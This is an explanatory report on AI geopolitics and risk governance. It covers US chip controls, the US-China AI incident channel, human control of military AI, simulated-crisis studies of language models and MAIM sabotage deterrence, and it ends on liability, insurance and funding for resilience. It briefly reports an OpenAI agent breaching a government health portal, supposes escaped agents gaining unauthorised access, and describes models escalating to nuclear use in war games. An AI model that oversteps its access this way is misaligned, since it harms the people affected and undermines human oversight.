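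It's hard to tell how much the controls have slowed Chinese developers. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, convinced many people that the controls had failed, although DeepSeek had trained the model R1 was built on with H800 chips, which Nvidia could sell to China until the rules tightened in October 2023. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

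The lag between the best models may also be a poor measure of the controls' effect. A developer can train one strong model with relatively few chips, especially if it trains the model on the answers of a rival's model, as Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing in February 2026. Running that model for millions of users, or thousands of military analysts, takes many more chips. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who favours the controls, estimated in December 2025 that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, would produce about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia that year. If his estimate is even roughly right, the controls limit how widely China can use AI more than they limit how good its best model is.

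Supporters of the controls argue that a longer lead makes the United States safer. In the earlier example, if controls extended the lead from four months to eight, American developers could complete six months of testing and still release first. But the longer lead helps only if they use the time for testing. Bessent has argued for keeping the lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use, which is a reason to keep moving fast.

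Critics answer that the controls deepen the rivalry they are meant to help the United States win. China now has a strong reason to build a chip industry that no foreign government can cut off, and it has retaliated. In September 2025 the United States extended its controls to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklist. Ten days later China announced broad controls on rare earths, minerals that factories worldwide need for magnets and electronics. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. At the end of October the two presidents met and agreed to suspend the new measures for a year.

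That episode partly supports both sides. The controls provoked retaliation that could have caused serious economic damage, but the two governments stopped before it did. Trading chips for other concessions also weakens the claim that the controls are purely about security. Trump has suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the limits are partly a bargaining tool, which might make them seem less hostile but less permanent.

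The controls have probably kept China from using AI on the American scale, and they may have slowed its best developers by some months. But they haven't given the United States a long enough lead to stop worrying about China. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, McGuire himself says that China remains close enough to believe it can catch up, which he thinks makes cooperation harder.

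### The incident channel

On 25 September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for warning each other about incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", while the Chinese statement calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' descriptions, which are otherwise almost identical. Neither description defines an incident.

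The first round had taken place earlier that month, during trade talks in New York. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led it, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. This arrangement gives the dialogue senior leaders who already meet often. But it also leaves AI safety to economic officials and ties it to a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027, so a trade dispute could delay discussion of rogue agents.

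The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and China said it would happen in November. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release. udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two sides had set the meeting for 27 November, but no public report appears to confirm that it took place. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but this was evidently not the promised exchange, because five days later Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described that exchange as upcoming. The officials may have met privately or postponed the meeting until the next summit, due in Miami in December.

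Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before the channel could work, each government would have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. He suggested that one trigger might be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

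A low threshold would produce many warnings about minor break-ins, which officials might stop reading carefully, while a high one could delay a warning until the victim had already drawn its own conclusions. Governments will hesitate to admit an accident that reveals what their laboratories can do. A warning could leave out details of the model and contain only the facts the other side needs, such as which systems are affected and how to stop the agent.

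### Lessons from earlier hotlines

The obvious precedent is the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis the year before, urgent messages between the leaders had sometimes taken many hours to transmit, translate and deliver. On 20 June, the two governments signed an agreement specifying the cable route, teleprinters and encryption. The link was working by 30 August, ten weeks later. Almost seven weeks after announcing the AI channel, Bessent was still describing it as something the two sides had agreed to establish.

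President Johnson was the first American president to use the hotline in a crisis, during the Six-Day War in 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, he told Moscow that American aircraft were heading towards the area only to investigate. The Soviet government might otherwise have taken them for an intervention in the war. A message about an escaped AI agent would similarly be meant to keep the other government from mistaking the agent's actions for a deliberate attack.

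An even closer precedent is a 1971 agreement that at least defined when the United States and the Soviet Union had to contact each other. Each promised to notify the other immediately of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon.

| Arrangement | What it covers | Published terms |
|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet hotline, 1963 | Any urgent message between the leaders | Route, equipment and encryption |
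| US-Soviet accidents agreement, 1971 | Accidents and unauthorised acts that might set off a nuclear weapon | Duty to notify the other side immediately |
| US-China statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | A short passage in each government's account |
| US-China AI channel, September 2026 | AI incidents, undefined | A sentence in each government's account |
| US-China understanding on military AI, November 2026 | Major military actions, according to Bessent | None |

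A hotline helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined. Chinese officials have sometimes treated such contacts as a reward for good relations, whereas American officials see them as most useful when relations are bad.

Relations between the two armed forces were better in late 2026. Their officials met on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications, and again from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters between ships and aircraft, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The two militaries were also working on a memorandum about preventing accidents, but disagreement within the American government had slowed it. These contacts may do more to prevent a war than the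 AI channel, because a collision near Taiwan would be dangerous whether or not AI was involved.

### Human control of weapons

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise was easy to make, since neither country is known to want to leave that decision to AI. The agreement also included no means of verification, and an outsider would find it very hard to check what software a country uses to command its nuclear forces.

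The promise does not cover the stages before the decision, where AI is more likely to matter. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more missiles. He was right, as the satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. If an AI system combined the warnings, estimated a 97% chance of attack and recommended a response, a modern officer would still be "in control" but might find it harder than Petrov did to disagree. Governments therefore also need rules for the systems that supply warnings and advice.

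Bessent said that Trump and Xi reached a broader understanding in Shenzhen. He told CNBC that people should be involved in "any military decisions", but also that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", which is a much narrower rule. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contained the agreement. China's account said only that AI should always remain under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that nobody has explained whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm every strike.

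This ambiguity matters because both armed forces want AI partly for its speed. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military hopes to make decisions faster than its enemies. He thinks that, without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. An agreement could address this by listing decisions, such as whether to attack another country's satellites or nuclear forces, for which each side would guarantee human judgement and enough time to exercise it.

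### Language models in simulated crises

Several experiments have tested how language models behave as leaders in a crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead fictional nuclear powers against each other in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it would do and then chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. The choices ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Random accidents sometimes made an action more violent than the one the model had chosen.

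At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, but all-out nuclear war was rare. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering. GPT-5.2 was cautious and usually lost in games without a fixed end. In games with a deadline, it became much more aggressive as time ran out.

This is good evidence that a model's restraint in one situation doesn't guarantee restraint in another, but much weaker evidence about a real war. The study covered only 21 games and three models, and the results may depend on how Payne described the stakes and the options. The models also had no population to lose, and no human teams played the same games for comparison. Payne doubts that any government will soon give a chatbot control of its nuclear weapons. The more realistic worry is that officials will ask such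 a model for advice when they have little time to question it.

An earlier study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, tested five models as the leaders of eight imaginary countries. All five tended to escalate, often by building up arms, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training was the most violent. Developers can therefore probably influence how a model handles a crisis, but an army could retrain an open-weight model or build its own.

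Max Lamparth and colleagues added a comparison with people in *Human vs. Machine* (2024). They gave 214 national security experts a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and had language models simulate teams of experts in the same crisis. The people and the models broadly agreed on strategy but differed considerably on particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive. The models' answers also changed with the wording of the scenario, so a staff officer who phrases a question badly might get more dangerous advice without knowing it.

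### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists doubt that agreements will restrain either country and want to rely on threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, argue that no state would let a rival's AI project bring that rival permanent dominance if it could stop the project. A threatened state would first spy on the project, then secretly disrupt training with cyberattacks, and as a last resort bomb the data centres. If every state expects this, none should try to race ahead. The three call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and regard it partly as a description of what states would do anyway.

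MAIM works only if states can detect a dangerous project in time. Large data centres are hard to hide, and drones and satellites have revealed a lot about xAI's sites in Memphis, but photographs from above don't show what the computers inside are doing. Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), notes that a new method might need little hardware, and that DeepSeek's progress surprised many observers. Hendrycks and colleagues expect spies to supply the missing information, since AI companies have many employees and weak security. Stronger security would protect a model from theft but also make it harder for rivals to find out what a company is building.

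Governments would also have to agree on what counts as a dangerous project. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about a project in which AI systems improve AI with little human help. Laboratories already use AI in their research, but no event as clear as a nuclear explosion marks the point at which that use becomes intolerable. If a government had a 5% chance each year of mistaking an ordinary project for a dangerous one, it would have about a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten years.

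Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), doubt that an attack would achieve much. Developers can keep copies of a model in several places and move the work to other data centres. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and was soon enriching more uranium than before. Bombing does more lasting damage to buildings and chips. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, drones damaged Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, and Amazon advised customers to move their work elsewhere. Delaying a developer may be enough if the attacks can be repeated, but the threat is then one of continuous sabotage.

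The hardest assumption to accept is that the victim would respond with restraint. Secret cyberattacks often go unanswered, because the victim isn't sure who was responsible or would rather not admit the damage. But a missile strike on a data centre in Virginia or Inner Mongolia would be an attack on a nuclear power's territory. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building such centres far from cities to keep casualties low, which would help but might also make a strike more tempting. Sabotage can also lead a country to continue its programme in secret. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein started a secret nuclear weapons programme with much more funding.

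In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply to their critics mainly by arguing that the alternatives are worse. They say that deterrence has never required complete certainty, and that an unlimited race or a treaty nobody can verify would also be dangerous. This is a fair challenge, but it doesn't fix MAIM's weak assumptions. MAIM would require a government to attack first, over a project that might be harmless, whereas mutual assured destruction relies on the threat of responding to an attack. MAIM is more convincing as a warning about how a race could turn violent than as a plan for keeping the peace. Its useful parts, such as clear warnings and better knowledge of each other's projects, don't require anyone to threaten bombing.

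### Other countries and the United Nations

The United States and China depend on other countries for much of their AI industry. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government has never let it sell them to China. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips. In July 2025 Malaysia began to require permits for exporting American AI chips, which makes smuggling through the country harder. These governments can make export controls work or quietly undermine them, and they could ask for something in return for their help, such as better safety testing or a working channel for communicating about incidents.

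Other countries also have reasons to want a channel for reporting AI incidents. VOA reports that Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, so the next accident may harm people outside the United States and China. A channel between only those two governments would not warn other countries. Other states could join it later, or set up a shared system through which any government can report an incident.

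China says it wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation". In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly global dialogue on AI. The panel can give smaller countries an assessment that doesn't come from the United States, China or a company, but it can't compel anyone to act on it.

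The UN has made the most progress on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human involvement. Governments have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 under a treaty on conventional weapons. In September 2025, 42 states declared the draft text ready as a basis for negotiations. The expert group had until the treaty's review conference in November 2026 to finish its work. Because the group decides by consensus, a single military power can block a binding agreement.

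The General Assembly votes by majority, but its resolutions on this subject aren't binding. In November 2025, 156 states voted in one of its committees for a resolution calling for progress towards a legal instrument. The United States and Russia were among the five that voted against, and China abstained. At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a voluntary declaration of principles, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

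Willing states could negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons without the major powers, as they did with landmines in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, but most countries did, and many destroyed their stocks. In 2025, however, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states began to withdraw from it because they feared Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons would face the same pressure, since a country that expects an attack won't readily give up a weapon its enemy has kept.

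## Who should act, and who pays

Governments are responsible for treaties and export controls. Many other measures against downstream harm depend on developers, DNA sellers, software makers or hospitals, and somebody has to pay for them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026) surveyed 272 experts in 37 countries on which AI risks were most serious, who was most exposed and who should deal with them.

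### What the experts thought

The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers in between. In September 2025 the experts rated the risks and could explain their ratings. In October and November they saw how the others had answered and could change their own ratings. Sharing answers anonymously should clear up misunderstandings without letting the most famous experts dominate. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

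For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each was within five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or the global collapse of democracy.

The experts estimated the chance of a catastrophe in two scenarios. In "business as usual", companies and governments add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. On average, the experts gave a 21% chance of a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks (a single category) under business as usual, and 12% with mitigations. For competition between developers or states, the estimate fell from 17% to 7%. The estimate for environmental harm was still 12% with mitigations, and none of the 24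 risks fell below 5%.

These percentages are averages of personal judgements, and the definition of catastrophe makes them hard to interpret. American agencies value preventing one death at more than $10 million when they assess regulations. By that measure, a million deaths would be at least 100 times as bad as a loss of $100 billion, yet both count as catastrophes.

The definition may also explain the high figure for environmental harm. The International Energy Agency estimates that generating electricity for data centres emits about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. At $190 of damage per tonne, an estimate the US Environmental Protection Agency published in 2023, those emissions would cause about $170 billion of damage in five years, although AI accounts for only part of that. The 12% average could combine the opinions of experts who counted damage this way and expected a catastrophe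 with those of experts who pictured a sudden disaster and thought it almost impossible.

The mitigation scenario is also vague, because the researchers deliberately didn't specify any measures. One expert may have imagined compulsory DNA screening and another a voluntary code of conduct. The fall from 21% to 12% suggests that specialists expect affordable measures to help, but it doesn't show which ones.

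The panel was partly self-selected, since people could nominate themselves, and each expert chose which risks to rate. People who specialise in a danger may worry about it more than others do, and earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than good forecasters do. About 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America. Many of the experts, possibly including Chin, also co-authored the study.

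The experts also rated seven groups, from developers to the general public, on how exposed they were to each risk and how responsible they were for addressing it. They held public authorities, including standards bodies, and developers of general-purpose models most responsible for nearly every risk. They considered users and the general public the most exposed, but no more than moderately responsible. They rated suppliers of computing power and data among the least exposed and gave them comparatively little responsibility.

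This mismatch is normal in other industries. Airline passengers can't inspect the engines, so the law makes manufacturers and airlines do it. The researchers point out that comparable standards and liability rules for AI are new or don't exist, so developers have little pressure to act. They also warn that when many groups share responsibility, each may leave the work to the others.

The survey can't settle who should do what, because the researchers didn't ask what any measure would cost or how well it would work. Their definition of responsibility also combined three separate questions: who causes a harm, who can reduce it and who should take the lead.

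### Restricting companies or preparing society

The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments should concentrate on preparing society. In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they replied to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had suggested that AI was dangerous enough to justify "extraordinary" limits on what companies may release. In their view, a measure is more extraordinary the more it acts on harm that hasn't happened yet, restricts people who aren't directly responsible, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process.

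Kapoor and Narayanan see nuclear weapons as a poor model for AI. Governments could limit the spread of nuclear weapons, at enormous cost, because fissile material is hard to get. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, so a government that wanted to stop dangerous models from spreading would have to license releases and restrict open-weight models. They recall that in the 1990s the US government tried to restrict encryption software because criminals might use it. Courts and later government decisions undid most of those restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking.

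They do accept milder measures, such as testing models before release to give defenders more time. Their second criterion also applies to some of the measures they favour. A law on DNA screening would impose costs on sellers who have never harmed anyone, just as a limit on releases would impose costs on AI companies. Preparation therefore carries burdens too, which is a reason to compare the costs and benefits of each measure.

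Kapoor and Narayanan are more convincing about why governments invest too little in preparation. Preparation requires lawmakers to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and thousands of schools, hospitals and local authorities to act, whereas a president can restrict a few companies with one order. Voters may also like to see the companies that create a risk bear the cost. American experience fits this explanation, since a single senator blocked the renewal of the chemical security programme, while the order that suspended access to two Anthropic models needed no vote.

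The AI Futures Project, a research group, disputes much of this. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, its response to the pair's earlier work, predicts that AI will begin to improve itself within two to ten years and soon become far more capable than people. The group argues that ordinary precautions would then fail, just as a password that stops a common thief may not stop a determined intelligence agency. It also doubts that wide access to AI makes a society more adaptable, since a government can enforce financial sanctions more easily through a few large banks than through thousands of cryptocurrencies.

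The group's worst scenarios involve AI systems that turn against people, which is a different problem from downstream harm, but its point about speed also applies to ordinary misuse. Open-weight models may match a new closed model's cyber skills within months, while European rules on DNA screening are probably years away. If defences take that long, a world that relies only on preparation will be exposed for most of that time. A delay of a few months won't solve this unless defenders use it to prepare.

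Both sides want companies to disclose more about their models, and the AI Futures Project calls the two perhaps "75% allies". They disagree mainly about what to do if AI improves faster than society can adapt. Delaying a particularly dangerous model for a short, defined period seems justified if it gives defenders time to repair important systems, as Project Glasswing tried to do. Permanent control over every release is much harder to justify, because it would cost more and would work only if other countries joined in.

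Another objection to relying on preparation is that poorer countries are less able to prepare. A company might release a model because American hospitals and banks can defend themselves against its misuse, but attackers can also use it against a hospital in a country with few security specialists. After a ransomware attack in 2022, Costa Rica declared a national emergency, and the United States later gave it $25 million to strengthen its defences. By the end of 2021, most people in rich countries had received a Covid-19 vaccine, compared with fewer than 10% of people in low-income countries.

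This objection is stronger for some measures than others. If Google repairs a flaw in Android, users in poor countries can benefit too, provided their phones still receive updates. Disease monitoring and spare hospital beds don't reach other countries in this way. Restrictions can also hurt these countries, because a cheap open-weight model may be the only one a local clinic or school can afford. Before a risky release, developers should therefore ask what would happen in places with weak defences, and rich countries should pay for some of the protection there.

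Others worry that emphasising society's duties excuses developers. Car makers used to blame road deaths on careless drivers, and American law began to require safer cars only in 1966, the year after Ralph Nader published a book attacking the industry. AI companies have a similar interest in emphasising other people's duties. Zaremba writes in *Resilience in the age of AI* that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on making AI follow human intentions, but that this now seems only part of the problem. He is probably right, but the view is also convenient for a co-founder of OpenAI. Safer cars and safer roads both proved necessary, and governments could require both.

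### The least-cost avoider

The least-cost avoider principle offers a way to decide who should act. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed it in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), which argued that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. A court or legislature should therefore place the duty on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, even if somebody else is more to blame.

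By this principle, responsibility for the air pollution in Southaven falls on the developer, xAI. It could have protected everyone at once by waiting for grid power or by paying to fit catalytic equipment to its turbines. Otherwise, thousands of residents would have had to buy air filters, which wouldn't protect them outdoors, or move away.

When someone uses an open-weight model to plan a biological attack, the principle implies that the DNA seller should act, because the developer no longer controls the model but the seller can still check the order and the customer. The experts in the Delphi study would probably have named the developer as primarily responsible for this risk, but at that stage the seller can do more for less money. Before release, the developer could also have acted cheaply by removing dangerous data from the training set or keeping the weights private. A full comparison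 would have to include what everyone else would lose from either measure.

The principle works best when one party can prevent most of the harm, but a cyberattack may call for precautions by the developer, the software maker and the victim. No company can cheaply prevent gradual loss of control, so only governments, perhaps acting together, could take on that duty. The party best placed to act may also have no money. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program can fix it more easily than anyone else, but it would be unfair to make the volunteer pay to protect millions of strangers, so someone else can pay for the work.

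### Why shared protection lacks money

Many of the best defences protect people who didn't pay for them. Suppose an early-warning system for epidemics costs $10 million a year and saves each of 50 cities $1 million a year. Together the cities would gain a net $40 million a year, but none would buy the system alone, and each would be better off if the others paid. Economists call this the free-rider problem, and the usual answer is for a government to fund the system through taxes.

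Governments also have weak incentives to prevent harm. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation. They estimated that a dollar spent on preparation saved about $15 in later damage. Relief is easier for voters to see than a disaster that was prevented. When prevention benefits several countries, no government can tax all of them to pay for it.

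### What liability can do

Liability gives a company a financial reason to prevent harm to others. It works well when the victim can identify who caused the harm and that party can pay. A terrorist who dies in the attack can't pay, and a hacker may have no money or live in a country that won't enforce a judgment. Victims will therefore try to sue the developer. To win, they will usually have to show that the model made a difference, which would be difficult in a case like the Las Vegas bombing, where OpenAI said the information was already public.

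Liability also deters less when losses exceed what a company owns. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected cost to society is $10 billion a year, but the company's expected cost is only $1 billion because it can't lose more than it has. A precaution that removed the danger for $3 billion a year would be worth the money to society but not to the company's shareholders. Rules that require the precaution in advance avoid this problem, provided somebody enforces them.

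The EU's updated rules on defective products cover software, including AI, and apply to products sold after 9 December 2026. People can claim compensation for injuries, damaged property and lost data. The rules exempt free open-source software supplied outside a business. They also don't help a worker whose job disappears because many firms lawfully adopt AI, since there is no defective product and nobody to sue.

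### What insurance can do

Insurance can make sure that money is available for victims, and it gives the insurer a reason to check the company it insures. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that insurers often run simulated tests of an AI system before covering it, in effect auditing it. There is a precedent in electricity, where American fire insurers helped to fund Underwriters Laboratories, one of the testing bodies that Zaremba credits with making electricity safer. But those insurers could learn what caused fires because fires were common, and nobody has comparable data on pandemics started with the help of AI.

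The insurance available is small compared with the liabilities AI companies may face. Munich Re offers policies of up to $50 million against errors by AI models, while specialist insurers think the largest AI companies may face liabilities of tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. In October 2025 OpenAI had about $300 million of insurance for new AI risks and was considering setting aside investors' money for lawsuits, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. Anthropic warned in the filing for its stock-market listing that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

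The main difficulty is that many losses could occur at once. A fire insurer can pay for one burnt house because most of its other customers' houses are still standing. If thousands of companies use the same model and it fails, they may all claim in the same week. AI Central's *The coverage gap* quotes an executive at the insurance broker Aon who thought insurers could absorb a loss of $400–500 million at one company but not thousands of linked claims.

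Insurers have responded partly by excluding AI from coverage. By mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 American states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Insurers don't necessarily use a filed exclusion in every policy. When a policy includes one, the loss falls on the business that used the AI or on the victim, who may be less able than the developer to prevent it.

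Some people in the AI industry want the US government to cover losses above a certain level. Nuclear power shows how this might work. Each American nuclear operator has to buy private insurance, and after a serious accident all operators contribute to a shared pool. Together, the insurance and the pool provide about $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress would decide how to compensate the remaining victims. A shared pool gives each company a reason to care about the others' safety. But an unconditional promise of public money would let AI companies keep the profits from risky decisions while taxpayers bore the largest losses.

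### What governments, foundations and companies have promised

Pledges to fund preparation grew quickly in 2025 and 2026, and many of the largest came from AI companies or people connected with them. The figures in the table come from The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026), Zaremba, the Hewlett Foundation (2026) and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. The last row repeats the funding for the British laboratory described earlier.

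| Source of money | Amount | Purpose and form |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, the company | $1 billion | Subsidised access to its own security tools, training and support, at first for American utilities, local governments, community banks and others |
| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion, with no timetable | Medical research and AI resilience |
| OpenAI Foundation | Over $130 million in grants, close to final in mid-2026 | Defences against biological and cyber threats, safer models, and research on young people |
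| Hewlett Foundation | $100 million over five years | Security risks from AI, biotechnology and quantum computing |
| Anthropic | $200 million | Work with governments on AI's economic and social effects |
| British government, OpenAI and Anthropic | £100 million from the government, up to £200 million from the companies | AI Biosecurity Lab |

These amounts aren't directly comparable. Discounted access to OpenAI's tools costs OpenAI less than the list price and may win it customers. A water company can use the tools to find flaws, but it still needs staff to repair them. Recipients of cash grants can spend the money on whatever they need most. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes another contribution in the form of access, in which vetted biodefence developers and American government partners can use a specialised model.

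The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion would be a very large sum for this field, but the foundation has spent little of it so far. It paid out only about $7.6 million in 2024, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). In March 2026 OpenAI said the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year, across medicine, jobs, community programmes and resilience. Most of the foundation's wealth is a 26% stake in OpenAI, worth about $130 billion that month. If an AI disaster destroyed confidence in the company, the foundation could have less money for dealing with such disasters just when people needed it. Researchers who depend on the foundation may also hesitate to criticise OpenAI.

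Anthropic's $200 million is small compared with its spending on AI itself. Hindustan Times reports that the company agreed to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month for computing power once all of it is available, a rate at which $200 million would cover about two days.

Government support is uneven. Britain is paying for its new biosecurity laboratory, while the United States decided to wind down mRNA vaccine projects. Another public programme, Britain's Alignment Project, has more than £27 million, including $7.5 million from OpenAI, for research on keeping AI systems under control, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. That research may make future models safer, but it won't help a hospital restore its computers after an attack.

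A compulsory levy on large developers would be more reliable than voluntary gifts, because donors can choose what to support and when to stop. The United States has an oil spill fund, financed largely by a tax of a few cents a barrel, that can pay for a clean-up when the polluter is unknown or has no money. A similar fund for AI could pay open-source maintainers, support free screening software and compensate victims whose attackers can't pay.

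A flat levy would charge careful and careless developers alike, so it couldn't replace liability or safety rules. It would also miss foreign companies that publish model weights without selling anything in the country. Ordinary taxes would therefore have to cover some of the cost. That seems fair for measures such as cleaner air and disease monitoring, which would be worth having even without AI.
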